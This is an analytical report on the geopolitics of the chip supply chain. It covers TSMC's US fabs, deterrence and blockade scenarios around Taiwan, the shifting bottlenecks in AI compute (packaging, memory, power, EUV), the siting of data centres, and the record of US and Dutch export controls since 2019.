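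TSMC's fabs in Arizona produce much less than its fabs in Taiwan. Only the first is operating, making 4 nm chips. It started production in late 2024, the year TSMC had promised in 2020, although rootnodes describes the project as years behind schedule. The second fab should begin making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after Taiwan did. TSMC plans to start moving equipment into the third, which will make 2 nm chips, in September 2027. If the third fab then takes as long as the second, production will start in mid-2028, less than three years after Taiwan's. TSMC may also build in Texas, but a fab there would not make 2 nm chips until 2031.

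The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production. At that pace the fifth would start production in mid-2030, and TSMC would have to break ground on the other five by mid-2028 for all ten to be running at the start of 2032. The 28 per cent forecast is therefore feasible but tight, and it also depends on Intel and Samsung filling their American fabs. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead wants America to make 40 and eventually 50 per cent of the chips it needs. American customers provide about 77 per cent of TSMC's revenue, according to UDN's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州*, so meeting half of their orders from American fabs would mean moving the production behind about 38 per cent of TSMC's sales.

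Japan and Europe are further behind. Supply Chain Connect's *Working Toward More Resilient Wafer Fabrication* (2024) reports that SIA and its partner expected both to have leading-edge fabs by 2032, but with only about a tenth of capacity between them. TSMC's first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, makes 12 nm and older chips, and its fab under construction in Dresden will too. The Japanese company Rapidus made prototype 2 nm transistors in 2025 and wants to start mass production in 2027, though it has never run a commercial fab. Intel already uses EUV machines in Ireland, but in 2025 it cancelled a larger project in Germany.

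### Do the factories deter an attack or invite one?

The journalist Craig Addison argued in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield* that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. China needs Taiwanese chips, so an attack would hurt its own economy, and America needs them too, so it would be more likely to intervene. The stakes have grown since then. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in its first year, close to a tenth of world output.

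Others, however, think the concentration of these factories in Taiwan could lead China to try to seize them if American export controls deny it the best chips. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese state think tank, said in a speech that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let q be the chance that China captures the fabs in working order, V the value of working fabs to China, and C the cost to China if they stop. The fabs then change Beijing's expected gain from a war by

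qV − (1 − q)C.

The fabs deter an attack if the attacker's expected gain from them, qV − (1 − q)C, is negative, which means q < C/(C + V). Here q is the chance of capturing the fabs intact, V is the attacker's gain if it does, and C is its loss if it doesn't. If V and C are equal, the fabs deter an attack as long as q is below one half.

The chance that China could run Taiwan's advanced fabs after capturing them is probably close to zero. The fabs need constant servicing from the Netherlands, wafers and chemicals from Japan, and tens of thousands of engineers who may not want to work for an occupier. In 2022 Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators that China could not run TSMC even if it captured the company, and in 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. With this chance (q) near zero, the fabs' value to China (V) hardly matters,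 however much export controls raise it.

Since US export controls restricted what TSMC may make for Chinese AI companies, China has had less to lose if Taiwan's fabs stop, although its phone, car and electronics makers still rely on Taiwanese chips. The controls have therefore probably done more to weaken the deterrent against a Chinese attack than to make an attack more tempting. Moving fabs to Arizona could also weaken the deterrent, because the United States would have less reason to fight for the ones in Taiwan.

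### The proposal to make the fabs unusable

McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. They concluded that threatening China with lasting penalties would be better than threatening it with a military defeat it no longer feared.

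The penalties for invading would include destroying the fabs, embargoing chips and evacuating Taiwan's engineers. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic trigger, because Beijing might doubt that a Taiwanese leader would give the order. They compared the plan to Sweden's threat in the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded. They conceded that no single penalty would be enough.

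If China is already unlikely to capture working fabs, McKinney and Harris's plan asks Taiwan to promise to destroy its most important industry just to reduce a small chance to zero. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a reply in The National Interest, adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles and that a chip embargo would punish China more effectively. McKinney and Harris accept that the threat fails if Beijing does not believe it, and in 2023 Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said his forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwanese facilities.

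The Swedish example also supports letting China buy Taiwan's chips. Sweden sold ore to Germany for most of the Second World War, so Germany could get it without invading. By the same reasoning, export controls make Taiwan less safe.

### What drives Beijing's decisions

McKinney and Harris explain China's behaviour mostly by factors other than chips. They argue that China would lose less in an attack as its forces improve, and that waiting becomes riskier as fewer Taiwanese think of themselves as Chinese, because Beijing sees peaceful unification becoming less likely.

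Past crises fit this explanation better than either theory about the fabs. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed. It fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996, after Taiwan's president visited the United States and before the island's first direct presidential election. TSMC was then well behind Intel. In August 2022, China launched missiles and held large exercises after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It had no comparable reaction to the American chip controls of October 2022, although they should have made seizing the fabs more tempting.

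This evidence cannot rule out that the fabs deter an attack, because successful deterrence produces no event to observe. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, complains in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that strategists credit their own policies when no attack happens, without studying why. But if the fabs restrain Beijing, they are one consideration among several, and a forecaster who watches only the chip industry will miss the events that set off crises.

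### From Davidson's warning to late 2026

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. This period became known as the Davidson window, and many people began to treat 2027 as an invasion date. According to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), Ronald Clark, who helped prepare the testimony and now commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his forces still treat 2027 as a deadline for their own readiness, not as a forecast.

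Davidson's warning is almost impossible to grade because China can threaten Taiwan without attacking it. The warning also led the United States to prepare, and if those preparations helped discourage China, peace in 2027 would not show that he was wrong. A prediction by General Mike Minihan of the US Air Force is easier to grade. He wrote in a January 2023 memo that his gut told him the United States and China would fight in 2025. They did not, and if he meant an 80 per cent chance, his Brier score is 0.64.

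American officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), an October Reuters report in The Straits Times. Their main reasons are that Xi Jinping's purges have delayed the armed forces' preparations and that Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The purges have cut a seven-member military commission to two active members, including Xi. The officials expect the danger to rise from 2028 if the governing Democratic Progressive Party wins again. Xi has not withdrawn his order that the forces be ready by 2027.

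Surveys of experts look more alarming, but people often misread them. In the Atlantic Council's survey of strategists published in 2025, 65 per cent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. The 65 per cent is not the probability of an attack, since all the respondents might agree if each thought the chance was 55 per cent. A CSIS survey in early 2024 covered capability instead. Most of the American specialists thought China could blockade Taiwan, but only about a quarter thought it could invade.

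Forecasting platforms have given lower probabilities of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Prices on the betting site Polymarket implied a chance well below 20 per cent for 2025. No invasion happened that year, so a forecast of 10 per cent earned a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. On Metaculus, a site that pools volunteers' forecasts, the chance of a full-scale invasion before 2030 has stayed well below half. Betting prices on unlikely events may be too high. Someone who pays 95 cents for a contract that returns a dollar a year later if there is no invasion earns about 5 per cent, hardly more than a savings account pays, so few traders bother to push the price of the invasion contract lower.

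A base rate depends on which years the forecaster counts. China has not invaded Taiwan's main island in the 77 years from 1950 to 2026, so the rule applied earlier to the Strait of Hormuz gives 1/79, or about 1.3 per cent a year. Counting only the six years since Davidson spoke, when China's forces were far stronger, gives 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. The width of the Taiwan Strait does not help a forecaster choose between these figures. For 2027 the officials' reasons support the lower one, while for 2028 a forecaster should wait for the election in January.

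### A blockade in 26 games

China could stop Taiwan's fabs without invading. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games that the think tank CSIS ran on a blockade of Taiwan. The scenario begins in 2028, when China declares that all ships bound for Taiwan must first stop at Chinese ports for inspection.

The designers gave China four levels of force. At the lowest, its coast guard boards merchant ships without firing. At the higher levels, China can use submarines and mines, attack ships openly, or strike Taiwan itself and American and Japanese bases. The other side also has four levels, from Taiwan defending only its own waters to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. The designers fixed both levels in 21 games and let the players choose in the other five. Each turn covered a week, and a game simulated up to 20 weeks. Models calculated which ships were available, how many got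 through and how their cargo affected Taiwan's power and food supplies.

In every scenario of a CSIS war game of a Chinese blockade, Taiwan's natural gas reserves ran out in about 10 days. Without new deliveries, coal ran out after seven weeks and oil after 20. CSIS estimated that if nothing got through, electricity output would fall to 20 per cent of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

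Taiwan could defeat a blockade by the Chinese coast guard alone, but not one by the navy. In war games without American intervention, Chinese submarines and mines sank 40 per cent of inbound ships. A ship facing that risk on every voyage would have about an 8 per cent chance (0.6⁵) of surviving five. In one game where American warships escorted the convoys, Taiwan's electricity fell to 35 per cent of normal and recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks, but the United States and Taiwan lost more than 100 merchant ships and hundreds of aircraft. Two of the five games in which players could choose freely ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

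The games don't estimate how likely a blockade is, because each began after China had already decided on one. They also excluded nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan would resist. The losses depend on the designers' models, but the fuel calculation needs fewer assumptions, and Taiwan can change the result. In CSIS's estimates for a total blockade, electricity in the eighth week was still at 80 per cent of normal if Taiwan had stocked up and prepared beforehand, but at 20 per cent if it had moved further from coal and nuclear power towards gas and renewables.

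The fabs in Arizona would not yet fill the gap. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even chips made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan for finishing, and a blockade would stop them too.

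## The scarcest input for AI computing, 2022 to 2026

Packaging was the main limit on the supply of AI processors in 2023, and it is the step that would keep even chips made in Arizona dependent on Taiwan in a blockade. TSMC still does about nine-tenths of this packaging, but other inputs have since become scarcer. The scarcest input has changed roughly once a year, while factory locations have hardly changed. To judge which supplier could slow an AI programme by selling slightly less, a forecaster therefore needs to know which input is scarcest at the time, as well as who makes it.

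### The limit in each year

| Year | Scarcest input | Evidence | Who could ration it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None for most of the year | Nvidia wrote down unsold stock | – |
| 2023 | Packaging, and so finished processors | Buyers waited 8 to 11 months for Nvidia's H100 | TSMC |
| 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix had sold nearly all its 2025 output by May 2024 | SK Hynix |
| 2025 | Electricity and grid connections | Microsoft had processors it could not plug in | Utilities, turbine makers |
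| 2026 | Memory of all kinds | Revenue from memory chips rose 369% in a year, mostly on price | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron |

Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion in August 2022, mainly for chips it no longer expected to sell. ChatGPT came out that November, and within months Nvidia could not meet demand for the H100, its leading AI processor. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the shortage was of packaging capacity, not of the chips themselves, and that TSMC was meeting about 80 per cent of its customers' needs. By February 2024 the wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months, according to UBS. Analysts estimate that TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 a year later and 75,000 by the end of 2025.

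The main complaint in 2025 was a shortage of power. According to Akimitsu, new generators in the United States now typically wait about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) reports waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had processors it could not use because it lacked buildings with power.

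In 2026 the shortage moved to DRAM, the working memory in every computer, which manufacturers also use to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) gives the research firm Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue approached $200 billion in the third quarter. Shipments grew only about 4 per cent from the previous quarter. If shipments grew at that rate all year, the average price must have roughly quadrupled.

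These dates are approximate, because packaging was still tight in 2025 and memory is not the only shortage now. But rental prices suggest that AI compute as a whole stayed scarce. *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a spring 2026 interview with Patel, puts the cost of running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. Better chips should have pushed the H100's rental price down to about $1 an hour by 2026, below that cost. Instead, some AI companies signed contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40.

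### How relieving one shortage exposes the next

An AI data centre needs wafers, packaging, memory and electricity in nearly fixed proportions, like the factory in the rare-earth example with an elasticity of zero. Let W, P, M and E be the year's supply of each, and let w, p, m and e be the amounts that one gigawatt of AI compute uses. The compute that companies can add that year is

min(W/w, P/p, M/m, E/e).

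Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest processors takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry has enough packaging for 10 gigawatts, memory for 13, power for 15 and wafers for 20. If TSMC doubles its packaging capacity, output rises by only 30 per cent, to 13 gigawatts, because memory runs out.

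The expansion also changes who has leverage. Before it, any cut in packaging would have reduced the supply of AI compute. Afterwards, TSMC would have to withhold more than 7 of its 20 gigawatts of packaging capacity to reduce supply, while even a small cut in memory would reduce it immediately. TSMC could still halt supply by refusing to package any chips. The yearly changes in the table therefore matter for a government or company that wants to ration supply or raise prices, but much less for a complete cut-off, such as a blockade of Taiwan.

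How long each shortage lasts depends mostly on how long new capacity takes to build.

| What a company adds | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Data-centre building | Under a year, 8 months at the fastest |
| Off-grid solar panels and batteries | 2 years |
| Factory for processors or memory | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas power plant | About 3½ years, or longer if turbines are late |
| Grid connection | 2½ to 5 years or more |
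| Transformers and switchgear | 3 to 5 years |

These times come from Patel, Newkirk and colleagues, and from The Asia Group. The table omits packaging, which Patel calls much simpler than making the chips. That simplicity helps explain why TSMC could expand packaging so quickly.

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and, according to Patel, built no new factories for three or four years. Demand for HBM then used up their existing capacity, since a bit of HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Chip designers can't easily go back to ordinary DRAM, because the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One stack of the latest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same stretch of the processor's edge would move at most 0.13.

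AI companies also now need more ordinary DRAM, because software agents do much of their work on general-purpose processors. ITHome reports that data centres now install one general-purpose processor for every two AI processors, up from one for every four. In the second quarter of 2026, HBM was cheaper than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM was much more expensive.

Early orders matter most when capacity is short. According to Patel, Nvidia committed to TSMC's 3 nm wafers well before Google did. When Google asked for more in late 2025, it learned that it could have perhaps 5 to 10 per cent extra for 2026. Patel inferred this account from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and acknowledges that the narrative is his own.

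### Memory leadership since 1970

American companies created the DRAM industry. Intel released the first successful DRAM chip in 1970, and Mostek, a Texan company, led the market later in the decade. Japanese firms overtook them in the early 1980s by making more reliable chips and investing more heavily, and they became the customers that Nikon and Canon needed for their lithography machines. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985. Japan's share of the world market peaked at nearly 80 per cent in the late 1980s.

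Samsung licensed a DRAM design from the American company Micron in 1983, and it kept building factories through slumps that made its competitors cut back. A 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan also helped Samsung by raising the price of Japanese chips. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and South Korea passed Japan later that decade. Elpida, which had combined the DRAM businesses of several Japanese companies, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it.

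In 2025 Samsung lost first place in DRAM revenue to its Korean rival SK Hynix, the leader in HBM, but it had regained the lead by the second quarter of 2026. The table gives each company's percentage of DRAM revenue. The 2025 figures are TrendForce's, from ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성* (2025). The 2026 figures are Counterpoint's, from Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

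| Quarter | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron (US) | CXMT (China) | Two Korean firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 32.7 | 38.7 | 22 | – | 71 |
| Q3 2025 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | – | 66 |
| Q2 2026 | 39 | 26 | 25 | 7 or 10 | 65 |
| Q3 2026 | 38 | 29 | 21 | 9 | 67 |

SK Hynix's strength in HBM became a handicap when the shortage moved to ordinary memory. It had also signed long-term contracts early in the boom, at prices that soon looked low. Its market share fell by a third in a year, although its revenue more than tripled. Yet the two Korean companies have together held about two-thirds of the market since the third quarter of 2025. South Korea's lead has lasted more than 25 years, so forecasting which country can withhold memory is much safer than forecasting which company will profit most from a shortage.

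CXMT could eventually threaten that lead. Counterpoint first estimated CXMT's share for the second quarter of 2026 at 7 per cent, and later at 10. With a second factory planned in Beijing, CXMT expects to process about 600,000 wafers a month, compared with 650,000 to 700,000 at Samsung. American limits on memory exports to China also give it customers who cannot buy the best foreign chips. For now CXMT sells mostly cheaper memory, and Counterpoint expects its share to fall as rivals begin selling a new generation of HBM.

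### Does cheap electricity decide where data centres go?

Electricity looks like a good candidate for a fixed condition because rivers, gas fields and sunshine stay where they are. If AI companies chose sites for cheap power, a forecaster could predict the location of data centres from an energy map.

Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the hourly cost of an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.50, which means power makes up about 7 per cent of the total cost. Companies will pay much more for power if that gets their chips running sooner.

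Newkirk and colleagues expressed this preference as a cost. They modelled a data centre with 100,000 processors at sites across the continental United States, powered by the grid, its own gas plant, or its own solar panels and batteries. They added the rent that idle processors could have earned during construction, at $2.40 an hour each, to the ordinary cost of energy. The grid was generally cheapest on energy cost alone. With the lost rent included, solar panels on a direct-current system, which avoids some equipment and energy losses, were cheapest at 85 per cent of locations. If gas plants took three years instead of four, solar was still cheapest at about 55 per cent.

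The lost rent explains the result. A year's delay loses about $2.1 billion in rent on 100,000 processors (100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 an hour). In the Permian Basin of west Texas, solar power of this kind costs 27 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with 6 cents for grid power. If each processor draws about a kilowatt including cooling, the difference is roughly $180 million a year. It would take more than ten years for that extra cost to match the rent lost by waiting one year for the grid.

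Counting the full rent probably overstates the cost of waiting, because a company that expects a delay can buy its processors later. It would then lose only its profit, about $1 an hour on Patel's figures. In the model, solar is the better choice at the typical location only if an hour of computing is worth at least $1.61, so at $1 the grid would be better at more than half of locations. An AI company with customers it cannot serve may value an hour at far more than $1, though.

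Evidence on actual data centres is thinner. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, followed American counties from 2010 to 2024 and found no clear rise in generating capacity before a county's first data centre. Capacity tended to grow afterwards, with the largest increase in the third year, though the margin of error for that increase includes zero. Ma concludes that plentiful power is not the main reason data centres go where they do. The study cannot really show this, because its main estimates compare each county with its own past, which cancels out lasting advantages such as a nearby dam. The effect is also small. A 2.7-fold increase in data-centre floor space was associated with only about 3 megawatts of new capacity, while a large AI data centre needs hundreds.

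Companies build many data centres where power is already tight. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2030 data centres will use electricity equal to nearly half of the power generated in Ireland and more than a quarter in Oregon, but less than a tenth in Texas. Ireland, Oregon and Virginia remain major sites partly because of their fibre-optic networks, tax breaks and existing data centres. The study used language models to extract companies' reasons from corporate reports, policy documents and news coverage, so its account of motives partly reflects what companies choose to say in public.

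### Texas and the Gulf

Texas has gas, wind, sun, land and cheap power, but on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's regulators to approve no more grid connections for data centres until they had audited every project in the queue. In April, Chen and colleagues had praised the state's "efficient interconnection framework", and the same spring, Patel said companies could avoid a lot of red tape there.

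The pause on data-centre grid connections covers ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, counted more than 1,800 projects waiting. Large customers had requested 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, compared with the state's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts. Companies often apply in several places and build in one, so most of these projects will probably never be built. But if even a tenth of the requested data-centre capacity were built, it would add 43 gigawatts of demand, nearly half the record peak.

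Abbott's letter cited affordable energy, a reliable grid and water supplies, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT stopped the study that would have decided how much power the first group of large projects could have. It aims to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (August 2026). Other places have followed. In September, DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, home to one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, had voted to pause new applications.

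A forecast based on Texas's energy resources would have missed the pause, though the pause may not stop much building. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause may not apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT, or to data centres that generate all their own power and stay off the grid. Some of the state's best sites for grid power are in east Texas, where Newkirk and colleagues found electricity below 6 cents and a wait of only three years. Parts of the far east of the state lie outside ERCOT.

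The Gulf states had cheap gas and very cheap solar power long before large AI projects arrived. In May 2025 Donald Trump visited the region, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the first users. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain made its own deals for Nvidia processors. These projects came when the United States became willing to sell the chips and Gulf governments were ready to spend. Chen and colleagues list the region's attractions as fiscal incentives, available land and state-led plans to diversify the economy, but not cheap power.

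The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top processors for each of Humain and the Emirati company G42. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, G42's share would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity. The United States had reason to be cautious, because Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese companies operating data centres. Iran's drone strikes in 2026 added a risk that comparisons of energy prices would not have included.

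### What forecasters said in 2023 and 2024

| Forecaster | Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Liu, TSMC, September 2023 | The packaging shortage eases in about 18 months | Capacity grew about fourfold by January 2025, but demand still exceeded it |
| Elon Musk, February 2024 | Transformers run short, then electricity in 2025 | Correct |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Power limits AI more than chips do | Fits 2025, but memory was tighter in 2026 |
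| SemiAnalysis, 2024 | AI models that reason at length will make memory scarce | Correct, though prices took about a year to respond |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Power and chip supply are the likeliest limits on training up to 2030 | Open |

The estimate of fourfold growth comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI trends. The SemiAnalysis entry relies on Patel's recollection two years later, so it is weaker evidence than the others. These predictions are also a small sample of the ones people still remember, which favours the good ones.

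The forecasts about power did well because anyone could look up the length of grid queues and the waiting times for turbines and transformers. Forecasters could also have foreseen the memory shortage from manufacturers' spending plans, which showed that they had stopped building factories during the slump of 2023. Low prices made memory look plentiful while manufacturers were cutting the investment needed to keep it plentiful.

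### Predictions to 2030

Counterpoint expects memory prices to remain strong in 2027 because the main new factories will not start producing until 2028. SK Hynix has committed at least half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large customers, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026). The same report forecasts that flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, will remain in short supply through 2027, with most new capacity arriving in 2029 or later. Patel expects phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027 as memory becomes too expensive for cheap phones.

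A forecaster should put the chance that memory is still the scarcest input in 2027 well above 20 per cent, because hardly any new memory factories can open by then. The 20 per cent figure comes from the past record alone. The scarcest input changed in all three year-to-year steps from 2023 to 2026, so the rule used earlier for the Strait of Hormuz gives an 80 per cent chance of another change in 2027.

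Sources disagree most about electricity. Akimitsu thinks the grid increasingly determines who can build data centres, and notes that new transmission lines take four to eight years. Patel expects power to stop being a serious limit within a couple of years. He counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, including converted aircraft and ship engines, and expects about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to bypass the grid. However, he considers the supply of electricians a serious constraint.

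Patel thinks space in chip factories will limit AI computing through 2027, and ASML's EUV machines will limit it from 2028 or 2029. He estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and the other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt needs roughly three and a half machines running for a year.

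Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV lithography machines. ASML can make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. That would be enough to make chips for 200 gigawatts of AI compute a year if none of the machines were used to make chips for phones, laptops or anything else.

By the same arithmetic, today's EUV machines could support more than 70 gigawatts a year, while companies are adding 20 to 30. EUV capacity will become the limit only if demand for AI compute grows several times over. If AI chips got half the machines in 2030, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week, or about 52 a year, for his company alone.

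The estimate also leaves out improvements in the machines, which have more than doubled in capability since ASML began selling them. A planned switch to stacking memory cells vertically would produce far more bits from each pass, although Patel does not expect it before the end of the decade. However, ASML would struggle to expand faster than he assumes, because its suppliers of mirrors and light sources have not prepared for it. Patel gave no probability for an EUV limit by 2030, and he sells data to companies that trade on such forecasts.

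## Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, 2018 to 2026

ASML's EUV machines, which Patel expects to limit AI computing from 2028 or 2029, were also among the first parts of the chip supply chain that governments withheld from China. The Netherlands has blocked their export there since 2019. Since then the United States has restricted AI chips, memory, chipmaking tools, rented computing time and access to two AI models, and has reversed several of these restrictions. Two political scientists published a theory of such cut-offs in 2019, three years before the largest of them, so the record since then is a fair test of how well a forecaster can predict cut-offs from a list of suppliers.

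### Hubs and the states with power over them

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The theory comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019), which starts with how networks grow. A few members, which the paper calls hubs, usually end up with far more connections than the rest, because newcomers prefer to join the best-connected members and many services become more useful as more people use them. Hubs are hard to replace because a rival has to persuade many users to switch at the same time.

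Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Banks built it to save money, but it also gave governments a way to put pressure on other countries.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect, and it can learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

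To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies at home that let it give the orders. The United States, for example, could collect information from American internet companies, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions that would let it cut whole countries off from the internet. If several states share the hubs, they may have to act together.

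The theory therefore predicts that states will apply pressure at steps that one or a few companies control, and that only states with authority over those companies can apply it. It also predicts that they will do this by refusing access or collecting information. But it describes what states are able to do, so it doesn't predict when they will act or whether a state that could cut off a rival will choose to.

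Farrell and Newman also expect hubs to resist change in the short to medium term, unlike Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who thought such imbalances would shrink as others filled the gaps. The evidence for chips is mixed. Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet and mentioned supply chains only in passing. A bank needs other banks to use SWIFT, but a chipmaker does not need ASML to have other customers in the same way. ASML's position depends more on how hard its machines are to copy, and the leading lithography supplier has changed three times since 1973.

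### Fourteen decisions

The table lists the main decisions since 2019. The third column gives a judgment on whether a forecaster with a list of chip suppliers, but no knowledge of politics, could have picked the target.

| Date | Decision | Target clear from a list of suppliers? | Direction | Main reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands withholds EUV machines from China | Yes | Tighter | American lobbying |
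| October 2022 | US restricts AI chips and chipmaking tools | Yes | Tighter | New White House policy |
| October 2023 | US lowers the limits and covers Chinese-owned companies abroad | Partly | Tighter | Nvidia had designed chips to fit the old limits |
| December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory | Yes | Tighter | Biden's term was ending |
| January 2025 | US issues the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Partly | Tighter | Biden's term was ending |
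| April 2025 | US blocks Nvidia's H20 | Yes | Tighter | Trade war with China |
| May 2025 | US says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | No | Looser | New president, protests from industry and allies |
| July 2025 | US allows the H20 again | No | Looser | Lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive |
| August 2025 | US ends exemptions for Korean and Taiwanese plants in China | Yes | Tighter | Review of Biden-era exemptions |
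| September 2025 | US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | No | Tighter | Blacklisted companies were buying through subsidiaries |
| November 2025 | US suspends that rule for a year | No | Looser | Truce with China over rare earths |
| December 2025 | US begins to allow Nvidia's H200 | No | Looser | Trump's decision |
| June 2026 | US requires licences for two Anthropic models | No | Tighter | Fear of AI-run cyberattacks |
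| November 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips | Partly | Tighter | Nvidia scandal and a cabinet dispute |

A forecaster could have named most of the physical goods in the table, but would have found it harder to predict whether each decision would tighten or loosen the controls. The first four American decisions all tightened them, so at the start of 2025 the rule used earlier for the Strait of Hormuz would have given an 83 per cent (5/6) chance that the next one would too. Of the next nine, five tightened the controls and four loosened them. Forecasting 83 per cent each time would have produced a Brier score of 0.32 on those nine, worse than forecasting 50 per cent each time. Another author would choose a slightly different list, but any reasonable one would include several reversals in 2025.

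### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American export controls cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a threshold share of its value, usually 25 per cent. ASML's machine fell below the threshold, although ASML had once promised to buy more than half of its EUV components from American suppliers. This was possible because the threshold counts only parts that would themselves need a licence.

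The United States therefore had to persuade the Dutch. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed in 2019 and the machine never shipped.

This case fits the theory well. EUV machines had one supplier, so anyone looking for a chokepoint would have started there, and controlling their export required the cooperation of the Dutch government, which had authority over that supplier. But a forecaster would also have needed to know that the Dutch would agree to give up the sale.

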